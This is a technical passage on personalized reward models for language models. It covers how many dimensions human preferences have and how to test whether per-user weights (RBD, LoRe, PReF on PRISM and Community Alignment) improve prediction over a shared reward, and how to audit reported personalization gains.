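Eldagla and colleagues measured the effective rank of a library of eleven named concepts, including helpfulness, factuality, confidence and formatting. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in that quality, and the average difference between their embeddings was the concept's direction. The eleven directions had an effective rank of only 3.48. Five concepts related to general quality had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. The researchers kept one of the five, added six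 style concepts, and got twelve concepts with an effective rank of 5.19.

A list of names can therefore greatly overstate the number of distinct directions. But 3.48 doesn't estimate how many ways people differ, because it uses no data on people's choices. It also depends on which model wrote the text. When the researchers had two models write pairs from identical prompts for six concepts, the two directions for "repetition" were partly opposite.

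### What binary answers, gaps and noise do to the count

The low-dimensional assumption is about rewards, but the table contains choices, and turning rewards into choices can add dimensions. Suppose users differ on two traits. Let angle $a$ be the direction of a user's weights and angle $b$ the direction in which a pair's responses differ, with both spread evenly around a circle. If users always pick the response with the higher reward, the answer is 1 when $\cos(a-b)$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. This equals

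$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left[\cos(a-b) - \frac{\cos 3(a-b)}{3} + \frac{\cos 5(a-b)}{5} - \cdots\right]$$

Each cosine contributes two layers, so the singular values are in the ratio 1, 1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅕, ⅕, continuing indefinitely. The first two account for 81% of the sum of the squared cells, and the elbow correctly falls after them. But the first six values alone have an effective rank of 4.8, and the effective rank keeps growing as the table gets larger. With enough data, the smaller values will also pass the shuffled-data test, since they reflect real patterns in the answers even though the rewards have only two dimensions. The distortion is milder when users are less consistent, because the probability of a choice is nearly linear in the reward gap when the gap is small.

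Effective rank is especially sensitive to noise. Adding twenty small singular values of 0.2 to the earlier 4, 2, 1 and 1 raises it from 3.4 to 11.5, although an elbow plot would look much the same. Effective rank therefore works better on quantities that a developer has already estimated well, such as concept directions, than on raw answers.

Missing answers have the opposite effect and hide weak dimensions. If a fraction $f$ of the cells contain answers and the developer puts zeros in the rest, the theory of large random tables implies that a dimension leaves no visible trace when its share of the squared cells in the complete table would be below

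$$\frac{1}{f\sqrt{UM}}$$

For the complete table of 100 users and 400 pairs, this limit is 0.5%. The simulated PRISM table contains nearly three times as many answers, but they fill only about 3% of its cells, so its limit is about 1.6%. A dimension that affects only a few kinds of prompt could easily fall below that limit.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the recorded answers avoids the zeros and the extra layers from binary choices. A developer can then apply SVD to the fitted individual rewards instead of the answers. To find interpretable axes, Eldagla and colleagues recommend removing what users share from these rewards and then decomposing the remaining differences. Unlike the columns of the basis, these axes don't depend on how the fitting program mixed the components. Estimation errors still add small singular values, so the developer should use held-out likelihood to choose the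 number of dimensions.

### Reasons, differences and learned components

Published counts of preference dimensions range from 1 to more than 30. These counts don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Some studies count the reasons people might have for a choice, others count the ways people's tastes differ, and others count the components a model needs to predict well.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) analyzes 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers asked GPT-4o why each voter might have preferred the winner. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons and grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. These covered more than 89% of the original reasons, and the most common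 were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

They then showed 50 people some of the comparisons, with the winner marked, and asked them to choose a reason for each vote from a list. More than 70% of the time, participants chose the reason GPT-4o had given, and 8.35% of the time they chose "other reason". They also favoured GPT-4o's reason over other reasons from the same topic, so the categories seem useful across topics. However, how often each category appears varies by topic. Humour, for example, hardly ever appears in questions about computer science but is more common in the arts and humanities.

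The participants were explaining strangers' votes, so the test shows that the reasons are plausible, not that they caused the choices. The number 21 also depends on the 1% cutoff. More importantly, a reason can be common even if people don't differ on it. The study describes its categories as capturing variation across individuals, but it never compares one voter's choices with another's.

A long list of labels can be useful even when the number of underlying dimensions is small. *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's writing style by scores on 41 preset labels, such as "formal", "vivid" and "humor". The system computes these scores from the user's past product reviews, generates ten candidate reviews and picks the one with the most similar profile. The full set of labels gave better results than sets of 5 or 10, but the labels may overlap heavily, and several imperfect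 measures of one trait can place a user on that trait more accurately than a single measure can. The evaluation also scored the system by how closely its wording matched the user's real review, which tests how well it imitates a writer rather than how well it predicts what a reader prefers.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses. This type of network describes each input with a few active features from a larger set. They used 32 features for each of seven datasets, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model then named each feature, for example "uses emojis". Using more features mostly added redundant ones and barely improved prediction.

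With the same weights for every user, these features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766, so the features recovered about two-thirds of its improvement over random guessing. They recovered 84% of the improvement possible with the embeddings they came from. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar analysis of six datasets, in which 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal.

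To find out which features divide people, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varied between annotators in Community Alignment. The weight on whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The second feature was also about format (whether the model answered a request for a draft with prose or an outline), so the two may partly reflect the same taste. Dozens of features help explain what people choose, but in this dataset only one clearly varies much more between annotators than the rest. Adjusting that one weight for each annotator improved AUC by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations.

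These standard deviations also show why the best $K$ depends on how many questions a new user answers. Movva and colleagues scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 across comparisons. If the choices are fairly even, $n$ answers estimate a user's weight on such a feature with an error variance of about $4/n$. When the weight varies between users with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate recovers this fraction of the variation:

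$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 4/n}$$

Recovering half takes $4/\tau^2$ answers, which is about 23 for paragraphs and lists and about 83 for the next feature. Ten answers recover 31% and 11%, respectively. A second dimension can therefore be real and still add almost nothing for a user who answers only ten questions. Well-chosen questions reduce the number of answers needed, and Movva and colleagues got larger gains from a few conversations when they picked examples that differed strongly in format.

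A model can also need more components than there are real dimensions. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who like or dislike 13 features of a text, such as its number of adverbs. They varied the share of users who liked each feature and tested on 500 users left out of the training data. Accuracy hardly fell when tastes became as diverse as possible, provided that the model had at least 32 learned features. One likely reason is that the model had to work out the features from the text and the users' choices. If each learned feature captures the 13 simulated ones imperfectly, extra features can fill in what the others miss.

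Eldagla and colleagues found the reverse with 60 simulated users whose tastes combined ten concepts. A single component with signed weights predicted 89% of held-out choices, and accuracy stopped improving by $K=4$. The ten concepts overlapped, and the researchers had left out pairs where a user was nearly indifferent, leaving clear choices that a rough idea of the user's taste is often enough to predict.

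A basis can be useful for predicting preferences without explaining most of the variation between responses. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose ten named dimensions each for moral dilemmas and for films. These captured about 15% of the variance in the embeddings, roughly half of what the first ten PCA directions would capture. About 450 people made 20 choices in each domain. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the PCA directions for dilemmas and about as well for films. An elbow in the variance of the *embeddings* is therefore a poor guide to $K$.

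| Study | Count | What it counts | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 21 | Common categories of reasons | GPT-4o's explanations of real votes |
| Wu and colleagues | 41 | Preset labels for writing style | Users' own reviews |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 3.5 | Effective rank of eleven named concepts | None |
| Movva and colleagues | 32 | Ways in which paired responses differ | None; real choices test the features |
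| Movva and colleagues | 1 | Features that stand out in dividing annotators | Real annotators |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 6 | Components needed with 40 answers per user | GPT-4o playing survey participants |
| Barreto and colleagues | 32 or more | Components needed to learn 13 planted features | Simulated users |

### A rule for choosing K

The shuffled-data test gives a sensible range of values to try if several people judged each pair. The final choice should rest on held-out likelihood for new users, at the number of answers the deployed system will actually collect:

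1. Fix the number of answers per new user, say ten.
2. Divide the users into a training group and a test group. Fit models with $K$ = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to the training group, with several random starts for each.
3. Estimate each test user's weights from ten answers, and calculate the average log-likelihood of that user's other choices.
4. Find the $K$ with the best average over test users. Then choose the smallest $K$ whose average is within one standard error of the best, calculating the standard error from the differences between the two models' scores for each user.
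5. Repeat with other random divisions of the users, and report how often each $K$ wins.

Suppose $K=4$ has the best score, $K=2$ is worse by 0.001 with a standard error of 0.002, and $K=1$ is worse by 0.005 with the same standard error. The rule selects $K=2$. If it selects $K=1$ in five of 20 divisions, $K=2$ in eleven and $K=4$ in four, the developer should report "two dimensions, range one to four, with ten answers per user", and name the population and the kinds of prompt. This range is somewhat too narrow because the divisions reuse the same people.

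Standard errors should be computed with the user as the unit of observation. Treating a thousand choices from 20 people as a thousand independent observations makes the estimate of $K$ look far more certain than it is.

A developer can test whether the procedure would detect another dimension by adding an artificial preference to the data, positive for some users and negative for others, as Eldagla and colleagues did in PRISM, and rerunning the whole procedure. If the chosen $K$ doesn't rise, the original result can't rule out a further dimension of that strength. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker preferences shows how strong a dimension must be for the procedure to detect it, and that threshold belongs in the report next to $K$.

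## Testing whether individual weights improve prediction

A fitted model returns weights for every user, including users with no distinctive taste. To check whether a user's weights are useful, a developer can predict that user's held-out choices three times, using the user's own weights, another user's weights, and the population direction. The user's own weights are useful if they predict better than both alternatives.

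### Own weights, another user's weights and the population direction

A user's own weights may predict that user's preferences better than the population direction does. If another user's weights predict them just as well, the improvement doesn't depend on whose weights the model uses. It may come from the model's extra parameters or from a poorly fitted population direction.

The opposite pattern, where own weights beat another user's but not the population direction, can occur when tastes are real but the estimates are poor. Take a single component, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of users' true weights around the average. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the error in each estimate. The expected squared error of the weight used for prediction is then:

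| Weight used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The user's own estimate | $s^2$ |
| The population average | $\tau^2$ |
| Another user's estimate | $2\tau^2 + s^2$ |

If tastes differ at all, a user's own estimated weight predicts better than another user's, but it beats the average weight only if its sampling variance $s^2$ is smaller than $\tau^2$, the variance of true weights across users. For the weight on paragraphs versus lists that Movva and colleagues measured in Community Alignment, $\tau^2$ is about 0.18. Ten answers give an $s^2$ of about 0.4, so the user's own estimate is worse than the average. A penalty on individual deviations helps by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average.

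A model's design can also make it less accurate when users are given someone else's weights. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, examined video recommenders that learn how much each user cares about different kinds of information, such as a video's tags and its music. On data from 27,285 users, giving people someone else's weights lowered one model's accuracy by 4.64 percentage points. But even with users' own weights, the model was 0.69 points less accurate than one that used the same weights for everybody, so the drop was not strong evidence of individual taste. The model computed the weights from the numbers that also represented each user's general taste in videos. When Zheng and colleagues gave the weights their own separate numbers, swapping them lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and the model was still less accurate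 than the one with common weights.

Differences in topic can produce a gap too. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that sorts news articles into categories using the user's earlier articles. Replacing these with a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. But a random user's articles are usually on different topics, and the category labels of the earlier articles, without their text, reproduced 86% of the gap. The researchers then trained new models on half of the users and tested them on the other half. For these unseen users, a random user's history lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, while a similar user's history lowered it by only 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

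The experiment swapped histories, but swapping weights can cause the same confusion. Weights fitted to someone who asks only about programming may predict badly on birthday cards because they were not fitted to that kind of text. Weights should therefore be swapped between users who asked about similar things. Zheng and colleagues also matched users by how active they were, and they swapped weights only after training. A model trained on consistently swapped identities would learn each person's preferences under the new identity.

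Setting every individual deviation $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves only the population direction, but comparing against this baseline can exaggerate the value of the deviations. Romanova and colleagues' trained model became 4.8 points worse when they removed the user's history, but a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points worse than the original. The first figure is larger because the original model had learned to rely on the history. A developer who finds a gain from individual deviations should therefore also train a separate model with no individual terms.

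### Splitting, tuning and repeating

Held-out pairs must not share responses with the training pairs. If a user picks response A over B, C and D, a random split might put A–B and A–C in the training data and A–D in the test data. The model can then get A–D right by remembering that this user chose A. Holding out whole prompts prevents this. Holding out whole conversations is stricter, because a later message usually continues the topic of an earlier one.

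The developer should choose penalties and learning rates on validation data that is separate from the test data. Suppose 25 settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 25 will then look about one point better than the average. One point is as large as many real personalization gains, so choosing the setting on the test data could produce an apparent gain when there is no real one.

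Training results also vary by chance. Romanova and colleagues trained one model twice with the same random seed and got accuracies of 74.5% and 73.5%, because some of the computer's arithmetic wasn't reproducible. Researchers can measure this variation by training the model several times, but they need a separate calculation to estimate how much the result depends on which people and questions were in the test data.

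### Reward Basis Decomposition on real users

Eldagla and colleagues ran this kind of test on real people's choices, using a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). Splitting each user's weights into the common part $\bar w$ and the deviation $\delta_u$, as before, turns the reward into a sum of two terms:

$$e(x,y)\cdot V\bar w \;+\; e(x,y)\cdot V\delta_u$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and the columns of $V$ are the $K$ shared components. The embeddings come from a reward model called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which stays fixed. Training fits $V$, $\bar w$ and all the deviations together, with the penalty

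$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u \lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

for $N$ users. The penalty applies to the products $V\bar w$ and $V\delta_u$, so the program can't avoid it by shrinking the weights and enlarging the components.

The main experiment used 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per annotator. Zhang and colleagues had told the annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. Eldagla and colleagues held out 20% of conversation turns for validation and 20% for testing, which gave 9,010 test pairs. They tried $K$ = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, with five seeds for each value.

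Skywork's own reward predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD predicted about 67%, an improvement of 0.030 ± 0.004 (standard deviation over runs). Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed RBD's accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, so the whole improvement came from the population direction. Since zeroing the deviations would, if anything, exaggerate their value, this is fairly strong evidence that the fitted deviations did not improve prediction.

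At $K=1$, accuracy is a poor measure of individual differences because every user's reward is a multiple of the same function. A user's weight can change the predicted choices only by turning negative, which reverses all of them. This happened in 13 of 1,000 cases. Log-likelihood would also detect differences in how consistently users follow the common taste. The results at $K$ = 5 to 20 are more informative because the weights could change which qualities mattered to a user.

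The penalty might have suppressed real differences. Tuning selected $\lambda_\delta = 10$, the largest value in the search, so the individual directions had little freedom to differ. Eldagla and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine values of $\lambda_\delta$ from 0 to 16 and found no benefit at any of them. With no penalty, the contribution of the individual terms was −0.0012 ± 0.0024. However, training stopped when the validation score levelled off, which may also have kept the deviations small.

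The researchers also found no gain among users with more data, whether the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. Similarly, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found no significant link between how many annotations a person had supplied and how well models of individual annotators predicted that person's opinions about text.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the basis and population direction on 140 users, froze both, and estimated only $\delta_u$ for 60 new users. This matches how a deployed system would use few-shot adaptation.

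| Pairs from each new user | Population direction | With individual weights | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

On average, individual weights never improved prediction. The drop at five pairs is smaller than its standard deviation over three seeds, so it isn't good evidence that adaptation does harm. The drop may also reflect the penalty's strength more than the users' tastes, since a strong enough penalty would have kept the predictions close to the population's. The population direction worked about as well for the new users as for the original ones, and beat Skywork's own reward by 2.9 points.

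The result was similar on PRISM, which has many more people and much less data from each. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 users and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per user. They report that a user's own direction and another user's were equally accurate, to within rounding, on both PRISM and Community Alignment. This comparison is less informative than the one without a penalty, because a strong penalty makes everyone's direction nearly the same, so swapping directions changes little.

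### Memorizing the training pairs

The researchers also fitted LoRe, the nonnegative method of Bose and colleagues, to the same Community Alignment data, after fixing bugs in its released code. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%, respectively.

At $K=8$, the shared basis alone contains 32,768 adjustable numbers, more than the roughly 27,000 pairs in the training data, so a model that size can memorize nearly every choice. Both methods' bases are the same size, so Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to RBD's penalties. LoRe did best at $K=1$, where it came within 0.4 points of Skywork's own reward, and got worse as they added components.

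For $K$ of 5 or more, RBD beat LoRe by 6.2 points. Removing RBD's individual weights leaves this gain almost unchanged, so it comes from a better model of what users have in common rather than from the weights.

### Planted tastes as a check on the method

A null result is informative only if the method could have found individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues first tested RBD on 60 simulated users with known tastes, who judged a common pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had instead judged responses written to suit that user, a single direction that detected "written for the person judging" could have predicted everyone's choices without individual weights.

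Users disagreed about which response they preferred in 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, a single direction for all users predicted 52% of held-out choices, while users' own directions predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. RBD could therefore find large differences in taste. However, it matched only about half of the users to their own planted taste and the rest to someone else's, so good predictions don't require a precise description of the person.

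The simulation also confirmed the earlier algebra about signed weights. At $K=1$, RBD predicted 89% of held-out choices, while LoRe predicted only 51%. LoRe needed a second component to match RBD.

For a more realistic check, the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. They chose one direction in the embedding space, removed the existing difference between the two responses in each pair along it, and added an artificial difference. One group of users preferred the response with more of the added quality, and the other group preferred the one with less. The rise in accuracy from 54% to 83%, mentioned earlier, came from an artificial difference half as long as the typical distance between two responses. Using a separate direction for each user gave 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a single shared direction, with only about 15 pairs per user.

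But the planted taste was very strong. If the natural differences between responses were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the typical difference along any one of them would be 1/64 of the total length. The planted difference was half the total length, about 32 times as large. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so this figure is only a rough guide. Accuracy was still 83% when the planted difference was made eight times larger, which suggests that it had already reached its limit. RBD must begin to miss tastes at some lower strength, but the experiment included no strengths between zero and half the total length.

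Zheng and colleagues planted preferences at four strengths in their video data and measured how well the fitted weights identified each user's planted preference, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. As the planted preferences got stronger, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.89 on one dataset and from 0.64 to 1.00 on another. These results don't fully support their conclusion that their null result reflects a missing signal rather than a weak test, because 0.57 is close to guessing and a natural preference weaker than the weakest planted one could easily have gone undetected. Testing several strengths is still better than testing one because it shows roughly where detection starts to fail. For PRISM, a developer could plant differences of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the typical length.

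### The smallest gain a test can detect

Let $d$ be the share of held-out pairs on which the individual model and the population direction predict different choices. Exactly one of them is right on each of those pairs. If $d$ is 10% and the individual model is right on 55% of those pairs, its accuracy over all held-out pairs is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 percentage point higher than the population direction's.

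Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison of two models can reliably detect. When both models predict the same $n$ choices, the score difference on each pair is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of about $d$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{smallest detectable gain} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. The table applies the formula to 1,000 pairs and to the two datasets, with gains in percentage points.

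| Share of pairs with different predictions | 1,000 pairs | Community Alignment, 9,010 pairs | PRISM, 15,754 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

These figures assume the developer compares the two models pair by pair. If they treated the two accuracies as results from separate samples, the smallest detectable gain in Community Alignment would be about 2.0 points.

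The figures also assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't. In Community Alignment, choosing the best of four responses gives three pairs with the same winner. If the results for those three always matched, the 9,010 pairs would provide as much information as about 3,000 independent ones, and the 0.9 in the table would become 1.6. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related test items, and finds that they can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Here each cluster should contain all of one user's pairs.

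We can estimate how much individual weights should have improved accuracy in the Community Alignment test. Suppose that annotators differ only in their weight on lists versus paragraphs, with the standard deviation of 0.42 that Movva and colleagues estimated. Suppose also that the population's reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, so that the population direction predicts about 67% of choices, as RBD's did. A user with 225 pairs made about 75 choices, with about 45 of them available for training. By the formula in the previous section, 45 choices recover about two-thirds of the variation in this weight. Using them would raise accuracy from 67% to about 68%, and knowing the weight perfectly would add only another half a percentage point.

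By this rough calculation, the expected gain is about one point, and the test could reliably detect only gains of at least about 0.9 to 1.6 points. RBD's null result is therefore compatible with the small AUC improvement that Movva and colleagues got from adjusting this one weight. If the two models' predictions differed on 10% of pairs, RBD's result would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 to 1.1 points from sampling alone. A gain of half a point is then still possible, but a gain of two points is unlikely.

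Other evidence also suggests that detecting such benefits can take a lot of data. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) examined samples of different sizes from a dataset of 48,445 joke ratings. The benefit of personalization was significant only in samples of 25,000 or more.

A developer can make the test more sensitive by analyzing strong preferences separately. In the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. No model can predict such unstable preferences well. PRISM's sliders allow a similar analysis, since pairs with a wide rating gap are probably less noisy.

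Finding out which users benefit is far harder. If each user has 45 held-out pairs and individual weights change the prediction on 10% of them, the standard error of one user's gain is about 4.7 points, so many users will appear to gain or lose several points by chance. In the news experiment of Romanova and colleagues, with about five test items per user, a tenth of users accounted for about half of the total effect. Randomly reassigning the results among users produced almost the same concentration, so it is little evidence that a small minority benefits greatly.

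Even large groups can be too small to test whether personalization helps every group. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) gives the minimum number of observations needed. With four equal groups, a required gain of one point and an error probability of 25%, the minimum is about 16,000 per group. Both datasets here are much too small for such a test.

### What the null result covers

The null result of Eldagla and colleagues applies to two datasets, one embedding model and rewards that are linear in the embedding. The researchers say it doesn't show that people lack individual preferences. People may differ in qualities that the embedding doesn't represent linearly, or their tastes may change with the topic in ways that one set of weights can't describe.

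The choice of embedding is a particular concern because Skywork is a pooled reward model, trained to predict preferences without regard to who holds them. It may therefore have discarded qualities on which people disagree, as pooled training apparently did in the simulation of Barreto and colleagues. RBD had more information available, since it learned its own components from the full embedding, but it couldn't recover what the embedding lacked. Repeating the test with other embeddings would take little compute, since one RBD fit takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor once the embeddings exist.

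The result also doesn't show that preferences have many dimensions. It is evidence against useful individual deviations at every $K$ tested, from 1 to 20. The same null result would appear if users mostly agreed, or if they differed along hundreds of dimensions, each too weak to estimate. Better results at $K=20$ than at $K=5$ would have been some evidence for more dimensions, but RBD's advantage over Skywork's own reward was about the same at every $K$.

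An average can also hide a benefit for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from individual weights. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found that models of individual annotators were more accurate for people who agreed with others. A tester should therefore use the training data to identify users whose choices often differ from the population direction's predictions, and report their results separately. Choosing these users by their test results would favor people whose choices the population direction mispredicted by chance, which would make any alternative look better.

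*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found individual differences using a different kind of model. Trained annotators compared responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, with 21 people on each task. A language model then used up to eight of one person's past judgements as examples to predict that person's other judgements. Examples from the same person worked better than examples from other people for 15 of 21 annotators on one task and 20 of 21 on the other. If the two kinds of example were equally good, 15 or more annotators would show this advantage by chance about 4% of the time, and 20 or more about once in 95,000 times.

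Accuracy improved most when these examples included the annotators' spoken explanations of earlier judgements, which give a model much more information than a binary choice does. Annotators could also answer "neutral", and how often each annotator did so was stable across the two tasks. Some of the gain may therefore come from predicting when a person will express no preference, which RBD's two-way choices do not allow. Even so, He and colleagues provide good evidence that people's judgements contain individual information that a model can use.

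Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) also ran a direct test with PRISM's own participants in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 of them back two years later to talk to several language models without knowing which was which. They had trained one model on everyone's pooled preferences. Another also had ten artificial tokens for each participant, built by combining shared components using individual weights. This resembles the low-dimensional assumption, except that the weights affect the text the model writes rather than a reward.

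On first responses, participants chose the individual model 31.8% of the time and the pooled model 28.5%, a marginally significant difference. After longer conversations, they rated the individual model 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference, but the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. Participants rated the individual model 5.78 points higher than a model with no training on PRISM, but they also rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than that model. Kirk and colleagues didn't test a model with someone else's tokens, so even the individual model's remaining advantage might come from its extra parameters or different training objective.

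## Auditing reported gains from personalization

On the PRISM data, LoRe scored 8.5 percentage points above a single shared reward model in one paper and 12 points below one in another. To judge a reported gain, a reviewer must check who supplied the preference labels, how well the researchers trained the shared model, and whether the test data contained clues to the right answers.

### Simulated users with built-in dimensions

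Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF largely on simulated users. For the Attributes dataset, they defined seven attributes of a response, each with two opposite traits. Under length, for example, a user can prefer verbose or concise answers. Each simulated user has two traits from different attributes, and a language model plays that user, choosing between responses to ordinary prompts. There are 21 ways to pick two attributes and four ways to combine their traits, which gives 84 users.

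About seven signed components should be enough to describe all these users, so the low-dimensional assumption was nearly true before PReF was fitted. PReF was tested on users and prompts left out of training, which is good practice, but the test users differed from the training users only in how they combined the same tastes. Someone who wants long, formal answers shares a taste for length with some training users and a taste for formality with others, so a basis learned from the training users already covers both. No test user resembled Farah, the earlier example of a user who judges every answer by its jokes.

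The design also puts the shared model at a disadvantage. Each attribute matters to 24 of the 84 users, 12 in each direction, so their choices largely cancel in the pooled data. The shared model can learn little beyond the preferences the role-playing language model shows regardless of its assigned traits. Under these conditions, PReF needed five answers from a new user to beat the shared model, and with fewer than ten answers its AUC was 10% to 15% higher. It also needed about 1/25 as much data per user as a separate model for each user.

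Bose and colleagues built their PersonalLLM users to match their own method even more closely. Each user's weights on the ten reward models are nonnegative and sum to one, as LoRe requires. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly a user's weight spreads over the ten models. The table gives the percent accuracy over training and new users combined.

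| Setting | Existing reward model | One shared model | LoRe | LoRe's gain over the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse ($\alpha$ = 0.001) | 77.3 | 86.4 | 93.8 | 7.4 |
| Moderately diverse ($\alpha$ = 0.01) | 77.9 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 6.6 |
| Near uniform ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 83.2 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 2.8 |

In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model. The 1,000 training users therefore form roughly ten groups of about 100, with nearly identical preferences within each group, and the 1,000 new users fall into the same ten groups. A new user's nine answers are only needed to identify the user's group. Even the "near uniform" users have far from equal weights. Their squared weights sum to 0.55 on average, about the same as if each user split the weight equally between two models, whereas equal weights on all ten would give 0.1.

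In experiments like these, tastes are mixtures of a few components by design, and the test is whether the method can find those components and estimate a new user's mixture. A failure would be informative, because a method that can't recover a structure built into its data is unlikely to recover it from real people's data. A success is no evidence that real people's tastes have that structure, because the experimenters put it there.

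Simulated users are still useful for comparing estimators. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on Attributes, giving each method the same number of tuning runs.

| Answers from each new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 78 | 56 |
| 10 | 83 | 80 | 59 |
| 20 | 85 | 80 | 61 |

The margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL perform about equally with five answers. PReF improves more than VPL with additional answers. This is good evidence that PReF estimates weights efficiently when its assumptions hold. The scores are labeled AUC in the paper's text but win rates in the table's caption, so it is unclear which they are.

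### Real datasets with simulated choices

Circularity is easy to miss when simulated labels carry a real dataset's name. GPT-4o made the choices in PReF's version of PRISM, while LoRe's results use the participants' own ratings, so the two papers' PRISM figures come from different data. Shenfeld and colleagues disclose the simulation and call for a large dataset in which several real users judge the same pairs.

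An evaluation can also be circular if it picks winners in the same way that one method's training data was labeled. PRISM's participants wrote instructions describing how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat non-personalized ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. A language model playing the participants decided the winners, and PReF, unlike the written instructions, had the advantage of training on thousands of choices made in the same way. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that a few comparisons reveal more about people than their own descriptions do.

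Some of PReF's lead may therefore come from learning what the judge generally likes. Its win rate on these data was only about 10% higher than that of a single shared reward trained on the same labels. That would put the shared reward at roughly 70%, also well above the participants' instructions, so most of PReF's lead over the instructions may have nothing to do with individual users. PReF's study with volunteers avoids this problem because people chose the winners.

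### How strong the shared model is

LoRe's published results on real people are more relevant to the assumption. On Reddit TLDR, with 40 workers, Bose and colleagues report 66.5% accuracy for LoRe and 63.7% for one shared model. On PRISM, with 1,286 participants, they report 71.0% for LoRe and 62.5% for the shared model.

The shared model in these experiments is a linear function of an embedding, with 4,096 parameters. It was trained on about 2,500 pairs on PRISM and either 2,000 or 3,000 on TLDR. A linear model with more parameters than training pairs can usually fit every pair perfectly, so its accuracy on new pairs depends heavily on the regularization penalty, the learning rate and when training stops. Poor settings can easily lower the shared model's accuracy by several points, and that difference would then look like a gain from personalization.

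The TLDR results suggest the shared model had too little training data. With 100 pairs from each training worker, the shared model scored 60.0% and LoRe scored 65.6%. With 150 pairs, the shared model rose to 63.7% and LoRe to 66.5%, halving the gap. Each worker had about 2,000 training pairs available. Using only a small share of them makes sense for studying how to learn from little data per user, but a company that had all those pairs would train its shared model on them.

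The PRISM gain is also surprising, because it is three times the TLDR gain even though each new PRISM user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average, compared with 50 on TLDR. Of the weights that Movva and colleagues measured in Community Alignment, the one on paragraphs versus lists varied most between users. Four answers per user would recover only about 15% of that variation. PRISM users may differ more than Community Alignment users, but individual weights are still unlikely to explain most of an 8.5-point gain.

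Two controls would show whether LoRe's reported gains come from personalization. One gives every user the average weights after training. The other trains LoRe with a single component, which makes it a shared model fitted by the same code. Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of components from values between 2 and 50, a range that excludes the single-component model.

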